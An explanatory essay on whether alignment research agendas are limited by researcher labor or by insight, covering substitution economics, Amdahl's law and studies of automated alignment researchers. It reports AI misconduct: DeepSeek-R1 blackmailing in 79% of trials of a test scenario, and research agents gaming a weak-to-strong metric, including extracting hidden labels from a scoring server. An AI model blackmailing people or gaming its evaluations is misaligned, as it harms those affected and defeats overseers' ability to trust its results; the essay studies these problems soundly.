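# Which alignment research agendas are limited by labor and which by insight

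## What does it mean for alignment research to be limited by labor or by insight?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable. The field is young and consists of several lines of research, or agendas, each with its own problem and methods. An agenda can move slowly because there are too few people to run experiments that everyone knows come next, or because nobody knows what experiment would settle the question. This difference has begun to matter a good deal because AI systems can now do much of the skilled work of running experiments, and the companies that build them intend to give them more of it.

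### The main agendas

Interpretability researchers look inside neural networks to find out how the networks produce their outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers in a network, so researchers have to work backwards from those numbers. A typical task is to trace the internal steps that lead to one answer, then alter those steps and see whether the answer changes.

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to judge AI work that people cannot easily check unaided, usually with the help of other AI systems. In a typical experiment, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and researchers who know the right answer count how often a judge who doesn't know it chooses correctly. A related agenda, weak-to-strong generalization, tests whether flawed supervision from a weak model can bring out a stronger model's abilities. Researchers measure this by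 performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability that a training method closes.

Evaluations measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. Researchers typically write a scenario, run many models through it many times, and count how often a behavior occurs. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) describes one such experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario.

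Safety training is further training that changes such behavior. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives an example from the company in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). To stop its Claude models from turning on people in this way, Anthropic wrote some example data and practice prompts, and some synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards during training. The behavior fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

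Some researchers deliberately make misaligned models to study them, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. A typical task is to train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether investigators who don't know the objective can find it. Researchers in AI control, a related agenda, design safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned.

Alignment theorists try to state the alignment problem precisely and prove things about it. They typically give a formal definition of a loose notion such as reward hacking (where a system earns its score in a way its designers did not intend) and derive theorems from it. In agent foundations, the most abstract part of this work, researchers ask what an agent is, or how a reasoner should treat mathematical facts it has not yet worked out.

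### Five inputs, and the one that binds

Suppose four researchers are building a lie detector for AI coding assistants, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags cases where the model reports finishing a job that it did not finish. They have planned sixty experiments, each of which takes one person about a week, so the team needs about fifteen weeks to run them all. Four more people would roughly halve that time, so the project is limited by labor.

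The team would instead be limited by computing power if the code for all sixty experiments were ready but each run took up its only cluster of chips for two days. New colleagues would have to wait for the same cluster. The team would be limited by data from human participants if the runs were quick but the detector had to learn from several thousand transcripts read and marked by experienced programmers, and only six programmers had agreed to do it. It would be limited by access to the strongest models if the small, freely downloadable models it uses lied so clumsily that any reader would notice, while subtle lies appeared only in a company's newest system, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

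In the last version, the team has all of these things and a detector that scores well. Then someone points out that models tend to be uncertain in the same cases where they lie, so the detector may only have learned to spot uncertainty. To tell the two apart, the team needs an account of what it means for a model to believe one thing and report another, precise enough to measure, and nobody has one. Running the sixty experiments again would not help, because the project needs a new idea.

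In each version, the binding input is the one that would speed up the work most if researchers had a little more of it and the other inputs stayed fixed. Which input is binding can change within a month. For example, twenty extra assistants might clear a team's list of experiments and leave the team waiting for chips. Whole agendas can shift in the same way. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments often need much less compute than experiments aimed at making models more capable, but adds that this could change fast. If pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, turned out to produce models that secretly work against their developers, researchers might have to try many versions of pretraining to find a safe one.

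### Two meanings of "labor-limited"

People who call an agenda labor-limited may mean that extra researchers would help it more than extra chips would. They may also mean that it needs more hours of work that people already know how to specify, rather than a new idea. Alignment theory is the clearest case where the first is true and the second mostly isn't. Theorists need hardly any computing power, so labor is scarcer than compute. But nobody could write instructions that would let a hundred competent people work through most of the open problems, because the field still lacks the necessary definitions or lines of attack.

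Jan Wehner, in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, treats labor and insight as separate factors in a model of which research areas AI will speed up first. The model covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. Each area gets a score from 1 to 10 on each factor, with higher scores meaning that AI should speed it up more easily. Alignment theory has the highest score of the ten areas on "compute vs labour" (10) and the lowest on "insight vs engineering" (1.5). Research on better pretraining algorithms has nearly the reverse profile, with 2.1 and 6.1, because there is plenty of engineering to do but too little compute to try it on. Tests for dangerous capabilities score about 7.6 on both factors, so they count as labor-limited in either sense.

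Wehner's numbers are rough, since they average personal judgments with ratings from three chatbots and the whole exercise took about a week. The factors are still worth separating, because a shortage of theorists relative to chips can make alignment theory count as labor-limited without implying that cheap AI labor (AI agents that do skilled research tasks in large numbers at a small fraction of a human researcher's cost) would transform it.

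The contrast between labor and ideas is more useful for predicting what cheap AI labor would do. In this stricter sense, an agenda is labor-limited when it mainly lacks skilled hours for work that people can already specify. It is insight-limited when it lacks a concept, definition or approach that more hours of the known work would not supply. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since people also find ideas by spending hours looking for them. If enough hours of searching reliably turned up the missing idea, an insight-limited agenda would also be labor-limited, but it would need far more hours.

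### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

How easily people can judge the quality of a piece of work is a separate question, and it strongly affects what AI agents can take over. Tasks are usually described as "crisp" or "fuzzy", terms that come from a 2024 post by Leike. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, as one with clear criteria for success, where experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, since hardly anyone could write down the criteria, but it causes no trouble because anyone can check the answer. The fuzzy tasks that cause trouble are those on which human judgment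 is systematically wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a good argument that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in capabilities research because testing alignment directly can be dangerous. Someone who wants a model to write better code can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent for alignment would be to give the model a chance to do serious harm and see whether it did. Charlie Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behavior of weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal about the model they care about.

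Work that looks crisp can require the same kind of judgment. An AI agent that probes another model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test situation, and how to interpret and present what the model did. Dividing tasks into only two groups is also crude. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify to dividing all birds into ravens and non-ravens. Some tasks, for instance, are hard to verify only because checking them is expensive, and cheap labor might solve that.

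Crisp work can also be hard. Proofs are about as crisp as research gets, but some need an idea that nobody found for a century. Reading ten thousand transcripts for signs of dishonesty mostly takes patience, though the work is fuzzy.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith applies a similar test to whole areas of research, and sorts them by how people evaluate the results.

In "number go up" research, researchers try to improve a metric. A lot of capabilities research is like this, and so is some alignment research. For example, a team can try to lower the rate at which a model cheats on coding tests, or to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) by a training method.

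Ordinary empirical science, which Carlsmith calls "normal science", involves looser questions, such as whether the experiment was well designed, what would explain the result, and what else that explanation would predict. He puts much of current alignment research in this category, including the study of networks' internals and the search for planted objectives. He also includes mathematics, because people have strong and well-established ways of checking it.

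The remaining kind, conceptual research, is work on what to aim for, how to define it and how to measure it. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods can do much to evaluate it at the time, so people have to evaluate it by thinking and arguing. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he lists early proposals for scalable oversight, attempts to formalize agency, descriptions of how AI might become dangerous, and safety cases, which are overall arguments that a given system is safe. Even a conceptual breakthrough as deep as relativity doesn't count as conceptual research by this definition, because Einstein's colleagues could test its predictions. Work can also change category. Debate between AI systems began as a proposal on paper, and researchers now run experiments on it.

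Carlsmith expects AI to take over work aimed at raising a metric most easily, then empirical science, then conceptual research, because each is harder to evaluate than the last. If developers can tell good output from bad, they can train a model directly on that signal, or at least keep adjusting until the output improves. Otherwise, the model may play to their biases or cheat on the test, or they may not know what to make of its work. A metric gives the clearest signal. Empirical science gives a weaker one, but experts in physics and biology have a long record of reaching agreement because the data constrain their ideas. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Conceptual questions can be harder to settle, and philosophers have argued over some of them for centuries.

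He also thinks that success with empirical work would help with conceptual work. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods. In one experiment he suggests, developers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialties, who cannot judge string theory well, then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. An oversight method that passed such tests might deserve some trust on conceptual alignment work, though string theory results can at least be checked against mathematics.

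Carlsmith treats this ordering as tentative. In April 2025 he already found the best AI systems decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and he notes that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. A more important limitation is that he ranks research by how easy it is to check, not by how much insight it needs. An empirical agenda can stall for years because no one has thought of the right hypothesis, even if the experiment that confirms it takes an afternoon.

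### Why the question matters now

AI companies plan to have AI do much of their alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI set out to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would then work out how to align systems far smarter than people. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP that the aim was to offload as many of the team's tasks as possible (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). According to Wehner, OpenAI now wants a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

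Part of the handover has already happened. By Leike's account, Claude went from writing little of the Anthropic team's research code at the start of 2025 to writing almost all of it a year later. By then it also ran standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers at the company were willing to give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike also reports that the team spent a good part of 2025 trying to get better results on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He doubts that this is fatal, since decisions that call for research taste, the ability to judge in advance which ideas are worth pursuing, take up a very small fraction of the team's time. This is decent evidence that skilled hours are scarce at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about insight, because a decision that takes an hour can determine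 whether the next month of work is worth doing.

The same AI labor will also speed up capabilities research, and Griffin sees it as a key question whether AI can take over alignment research as fast. The answer depends partly on what limits each field. Wehner describes a scenario in which AI has made capabilities research ten times faster by 2030, while alignment research still lacks conceptual insights and clear feedback and doesn't get its own large speed-up until 2032. In a more optimistic version, capabilities research is limited mainly by compute, so the extra labor helps it little, and researchers have solved the key safety problems by the time AI can make capabilities research much faster.

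## How much does cheap labor help when the other inputs stay fixed?

Suppose an interpretability project takes ten weeks. The researchers spend eight of those weeks writing code, running experiments and reading the output, and the other two deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI agents do the eight weeks of work a hundred times faster, that part takes less than half a working day. The whole project still takes just over two weeks, which is only 4.8 times faster than before.

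### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. In the example f is 0.8 and s is 100, which gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even infinitely fast agents would only bring the gain to 5, because the two weeks of deciding would remain. At this point it is worth much more to widen what the agents can do than to make them faster. Agents that worked a thousand times faster would raise the gain from 4.8 to just under 5. Agents that took over half of the remaining two weeks, at the old hundredfold speed, would raise it to 9.2.

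Real projects have more than two parts, and *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a version of the law that covers them. Each part's share of the original time is divided by that part's speed-up, and the overall speed-up is 1 over the sum of the results. If coding takes half the time and becomes 100 times faster, reading transcripts takes 30% and becomes three times faster, and judgment takes 20% and doesn't change, the project becomes about 3.3 times faster. Judgment then takes up about two thirds of the remaining time.

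*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI agents. More agents speed up the routine subtasks but not the novel ones, which need human thought. The paper also cites Gustafson's law, the 1988 counterpoint that people who get more processors often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The interpretability team could likewise keep its ten-week schedule and run a hundred times as many experiments. How much more it would learn depends on whether extra experiments can make up for a lack of extra thinking. We can't use Amdahl's law to answer that, because it takes the mix of tasks as given.

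### When one input can replace another

Economists handle this with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for AI research:

Y = (a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments and L is skilled labor, each measured as a multiple of its level today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute in today's mix, and 1 − a is the importance of labor. The elasticity is σ (sigma). When σ is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).

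The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

If labor increases by a factor of 100, compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weight, then at an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and effort increases by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Amdahl's law gives the same result when half the work is sped up by a factor of 100. At an elasticity of 1, effort increases by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. At 2, it increases by a factor of (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

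| Elasticity | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

When labor and the other inputs are complements (an elasticity of substitution below 1), adding labor alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labor brings output most of the way to that ceiling. At 0.83, the ceiling is much higher, and a thousand times the labor brings output to only a third of it.

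The effect of extra labor also depends on the weight given to each input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab spends its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the budget. Labor takes about 70% of research spending in the US overall, according to official figures cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At leading AI labs, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute at about two thirds of research spending, which leaves one third for people. At an elasticity of 1, a hundred times the labor would multiply effort by about 25 with the overall US share and by less than 5 with the AI labs' share.

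### What is the elasticity in AI research?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labor and compute can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they measured how compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Compute per employee rose steeply with that ratio, giving an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labor and compute good substitutes.

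They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. An informative experiment may have to grow as the best models grow, so they divided each company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, which gives a rough number of near-frontier experiments. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a lab gains nothing from extra researchers unless it can also run more experiments.

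Both numbers come from the same history. Computation got cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it could replace people. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, apparently because staff could not replace them.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The higher elasticity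 is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They call the results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the evidence on compute as mixed. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research.) Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83, but borrowed these values from models of economic growth.

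Tadepalli's elasticity is also slightly different because it measures how well research tasks can replace one another. Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks and a lab can run unlimited AI labor. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, the elasticity is zero and output can reach at most 5 times the human-only level, as Amdahl's law predicts. At an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's formula gives a ceiling of about 62 times. People move to the fifth of the tasks that only they can do, and the lab does far more of the tasks AI can do for each one that needs a person. However, this model leaves out compute for experiments, so the ceiling of 62 times reflects only the limit on human labor.

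Productivity records at AI companies don't reveal the elasticity either. Engineers at Anthropic merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, according to figures in Cunningham and colleagues. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates that an increase of this size raises overall researcher productivity about 2.8 times, for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2. If coding and other research work are complements, researchers shift time away from coding, so each hour of coding must have sped up by more than eight times, but the extra code is worth less. If they are substitutes, researchers shift time toward coding, so the speedup per hour is smaller, but the extra code is worth more. In both cases the two effects nearly cancel. The increase in code output is therefore consistent with further coding help being worth very little or a lot.

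A direct test would be to assign research teams random amounts of labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why alignment research could be different

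Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an estimate from US manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. With equal weights on the two, that would cap the gain from unlimited labor at five or six times. There are good reasons to be cautious about applying such estimates to any new field. The studies typically observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by a factor of about two, while cheap AI labor could change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Finally, long-run estimates tend to be higher, because over time people find ways of working that make better use of whatever has become abundant.

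Forethought concludes that the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because researchers who think through what they would do with abundant labor find a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. That is an informed guess, and those researchers could easily underestimate how often they would have to wait for results. The point about reorganizing seems stronger. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts that coding automation will matter less and less as a lab runs short of compute for experiments, but one of its forecasters expects labs with vast amounts of labor to move to research that needs less compute.

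Alignment researchers can do that more easily in some agendas than in others. Their experiments often need less compute than capabilities experiments, as Carlsmith observed, so the budgets of whole AI companies are a poor guide to the weights. The estimates also concern progress in training efficiency, which researchers can at least quantify.

A larger problem is that the formula treats all labor as the same, so a hundred extra transcript readers count as much as a hundred extra theorists. For an insight-limited agenda such as alignment theory, the fixed input in the formula should be insight. The elasticity of substitution between insight and routine work could be close to zero, whatever the elasticity between labor and compute is.

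### Parallel and serial work

A hundred researchers may also achieve much less than a hundred times what one can. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing. Growth economists usually allow for duplicated work by raising research effort to a power λ of 1 or less. If λ were 0.5, the tenfold rise in effort from the earlier example would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

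Trammell argues that even this is too generous, because it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In practice, some steps have to wait for others. Some computations in a training run depend on earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues note that large runs can take three months or more. Agents also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid all having the same idea. AI agents can share code and logs easily, but copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how many agents can usefully work at once. They could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, and seeing when the extra agents start repeating each other's work.

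A lot of empirical alignment work can be done in parallel. Someone testing a new safeguard for AI control doesn't have to wait for colleagues studying how a model's personality changes with training, or know much about their project. Much of alignment theory and agent foundations is more serial. For example, researchers who want to know how the concepts inside a model correspond to human ones may need to make progress on one central problem before they can work on most of the later questions. They can't split that problem among a hundred agents if nobody understands it well enough to break it into parts.

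Speeding up AI agents can help even when adding more of them can't. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents an imaginary AI company with the same total compute as a real one, but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a large force of fast automated researchers to make correspondingly more. Speed matters particularly in theory, where researchers rarely wait for training runs, so an AI that could do each step of the reasoning could finish a long chain of steps quickly. A team waiting for a three-month training run would gain much less from thinking faster.

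How soon cheap labor helps an agenda also depends on whether the agenda contains short problems that agents can finish by themselves. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. An agenda that divides into tasks of a few hours can therefore use cheap labor earlier than one whose smallest useful piece takes a month. Tasks that can be done in parallel aren't necessarily short. A hundred people can build a hundred training environments side by side, but each may still take weeks.

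Tadepalli calculates that AI can take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work each time the length of task it can handle doubles, with a plausible range of about 30% to 73%. The estimate uses the lengths of 96 tasks on which the evaluation nonprofit METR tests AI systems. In METR's data, the length of task AI can handle has doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023, so AI would take over the remaining work very quickly. But METR's tasks are software and research tasks with measured completion times, and progress would be slower in an agenda where most of the work goes into a few very long problems.

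### Do human and AI research add up or multiply?

The same arithmetic applies when people and AI agents work together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 990, doubling the human part raises the total by 1%. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers, and the results depend on how well they direct and judge the work. Doubling the human factor doubles the output, however much AI labor there is.

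The additive model corresponds to an extremely high elasticity, since a unit of AI work can replace a unit of human work without limit. The multiplicative model corresponds to an elasticity of 1, and enough AI labor can still make up for any shortage of human understanding, because 1 × 1,000 is the same as 10 × 100. Gietelink Oldenziel's description of overworked research managers suggests an elasticity below 1. If two supervisors can properly judge twenty results a week and their agents already produce two thousand, the elasticity is close to zero, and another thousand agents will add nothing.

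A commenter on the post objected that supervising skill wouldn't remain the bottleneck for long. People who want AI to solve a particular problem could become better supervisors by studying it, while work on scalable oversight would help with everyone's problems at once and let developers use stronger models at the same risk of catastrophe. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody can measure that risk scientifically. Experts' probabilities of doom range from 0.0001% to 99%, and better estimates would require the fundamental research that the commenter treated as less urgent. One participant then suggested that experts would disagree much less about one well-tested model in a specific deployment, and that "the same risk" could mean that a company's safety team is equally worried about two plans.

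The objection shows that developers could run short of models they dare to use before they run short of good supervisors, but it is less convincing on whether people could judge what the stronger models produced. Another commenter reported getting value from language models only on questions they could almost answer already, because only then could they spot a wrong answer quickly. How much this limits the value of extra labor probably depends on the task. A proof checker can get through two thousand proofs in a week, so the additive model may be roughly right once people have stated precisely what they want proved. When agents report on what a weaker model's behavior implies about a stronger one, a person may have to weigh each argument, and extra agents would mostly add to the reports waiting for review.

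## Which agendas run mainly on researcher hours, and what happened when AI agents supplied them?

Suppose a company finds that its chatbot gives up a correct answer as soon as the user objects. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes how people have usually fixed such problems. Someone identifies the risk, decides how the model should behave instead, builds a dataset and fine-tunes the model on it, and often must repeat the cycle several times before the behavior is gone. A competent researcher already knows how to do nearly all of this, but it takes a lot of time.

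In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also think human time limits this kind of safety training much more than computing power does. In their main experiments, one attempt at a fix meant training a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and scoring the result on public benchmarks. They paid roughly $4 an hour to run an AI agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher.

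Anthropic points out that evaluations take a long time to develop and can then go stale, because the questions leak into the training data of later models or the models become too capable for the test. But once a researcher can describe the behavior to be measured, most of the remaining work is routine. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) introduces a tool that takes such a description, generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behavior occurs. Its measurements correlate strongly with its developers' own hand-made labels.

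Auditors, who probe models for hidden or unwanted behavior, are also short of time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that Anthropic researchers built to help them. One writes behavioral evaluations, and 88% of these measured what they were supposed to. Another holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it found seven of the ten behaviors that the researchers had planted in test models. The researchers knew it had missed three only because they had planted the behaviors.

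### Automating a pipeline and automating research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a process that people have designed, with some adaptation to each case. In research automation, AI does the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. In 2025, Hobbhahn thought that developers could already automate many safety pipelines but was much more skeptical about automating research.

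For evaluations, Hobbhahn imagined agents that continuously build and improve test environments while people decide which dangers to test for. In monitoring, where one AI system watches another for bad behavior, he expected better execution of small changes to bring a lot of progress with almost no new insight. Such changes include rewording a monitor's instructions or training it on a different mix of data. In interpretability, he thought the repetitive parts, such as labeling what each feature inside a network responds to, would be easy to automate once someone had answered the conceptual question behind them.

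A3, for example, is an automated pipeline that starts from one example of bad behavior and proposes kinds of request that might trigger it. For each kind, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that resemble them. It then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the training settings and data mix each time. The target is a failure rate below 5%, with at most a 1% loss on capability benchmarks and as few refusals of harmless requests as possible.

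Zhang and colleagues reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68% to 42% on an existing sycophancy benchmark, which measures how readily a model defers to the user's opinion. Its scores on two capability benchmarks barely changed. A second model improved by only a little over two percentage points. It lost its other abilities so easily that the agent used 85% of the training mix to preserve them. Someone would have had to discover this by trial and error anyway, which is the kind of labor agents can supply cheaply.

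Building an evaluation is harder to reduce to a pipeline, because so much depends on the specification. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build entire benchmarks of research skill, including the tasks, reference solutions and grading. Without human direction, it produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, leaving hardly any room to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. They also had it build a benchmark on whether a paper's authors had addressed a reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a one-sentence brief and 65.9 on the version built from a detailed specification and hand-picked source material.

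A lower score can mean that a task is impossible rather than that the test is better, so Li and colleagues had an AI judge check each draft. The judge caught real defects, including a draft in which files meant to contain neutral evidence revealed the answers. The comparison includes only one run without human direction, and in that run the agent also chose its own subject. Still, it suggests that agents can supply most of the hours needed to build a benchmark, while a detailed specification from a person makes a large difference. The detailed specification helped less on a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where it lowered the score from 90.7 to 84.4.

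### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a research problem instead of a pipeline. They wrote that alignment has far more exciting directions than people to work on them, and wanted to see whether AI labor could fill the gap. The problem came from weak-to-strong generalization, where a weak model stands in for people and a strong model stands in for a future system that knows more than they do.

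The main version used pairs of chatbot replies. A model with half a billion parameters judged which reply was better and often got it wrong. A model with 4 billion parameters had to learn from those judgments without seeing the correct answers. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the formula for the score, performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

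The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR would be 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own workspace and could share findings and code. The correct answers were on a separate server, which returned only a score. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

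Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive, but a few seemed alien to them. One of the stranger methods checked whether the weak teacher's label for each example fitted the labels of examples that the strong model represents similarly internally. It then trained the strong model only on the half of the data where the labels fitted best, which alone gave a PGR of 0.75.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let them use the test data to choose between methods. The result is good evidence that a lot of cheap labor can solve this problem,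 but it doesn't show whether an hour of Claude's work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's.

The methods' results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

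The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate where the teacher is probably wrong, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to be much use. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too simple. They may be right, and one failed transfer is weak evidence, but nobody has yet shown that the 800 hours produced anything useful for a real product.

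### A little direction went a long way

Each of the nine agents got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as a suggestion to use interpretability tools or to consider giving some training examples more weight. When the researchers left these hints out, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed much more slowly and ended with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the human baseline.

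In smaller development runs, more detailed direction made agents do worse, whether it was a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. When agents organized their own work, they would run a quick, small experiment to check an assumption before starting a full training run. The useful human contribution was therefore small, since nine vague hints can't have taken long to write, yet they made several hundred agent-hours noticeably more productive.

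People had made a much larger contribution before the agents started. Hobbhahn had listed scalable oversight, which is closely related to weak-to-strong generalization, among the areas limited mostly by concepts. In 2023, other researchers turned a vague worry about supervising smarter systems into an experiment with a numerical result. That let the agents make progress on weak-to-strong generalization, because the remaining work mostly needed researcher hours.

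Agents also cheated to raise the number. On the math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On the code problems, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents even extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The team detected and disqualified these entries, but none of its members had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others.

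Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. The agents' cheating makes this easy to believe for problems like this one. The conclusion is much less convincing for alignment research as a whole, as is Anthropic's suggestion that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Anthropic itself says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

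### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

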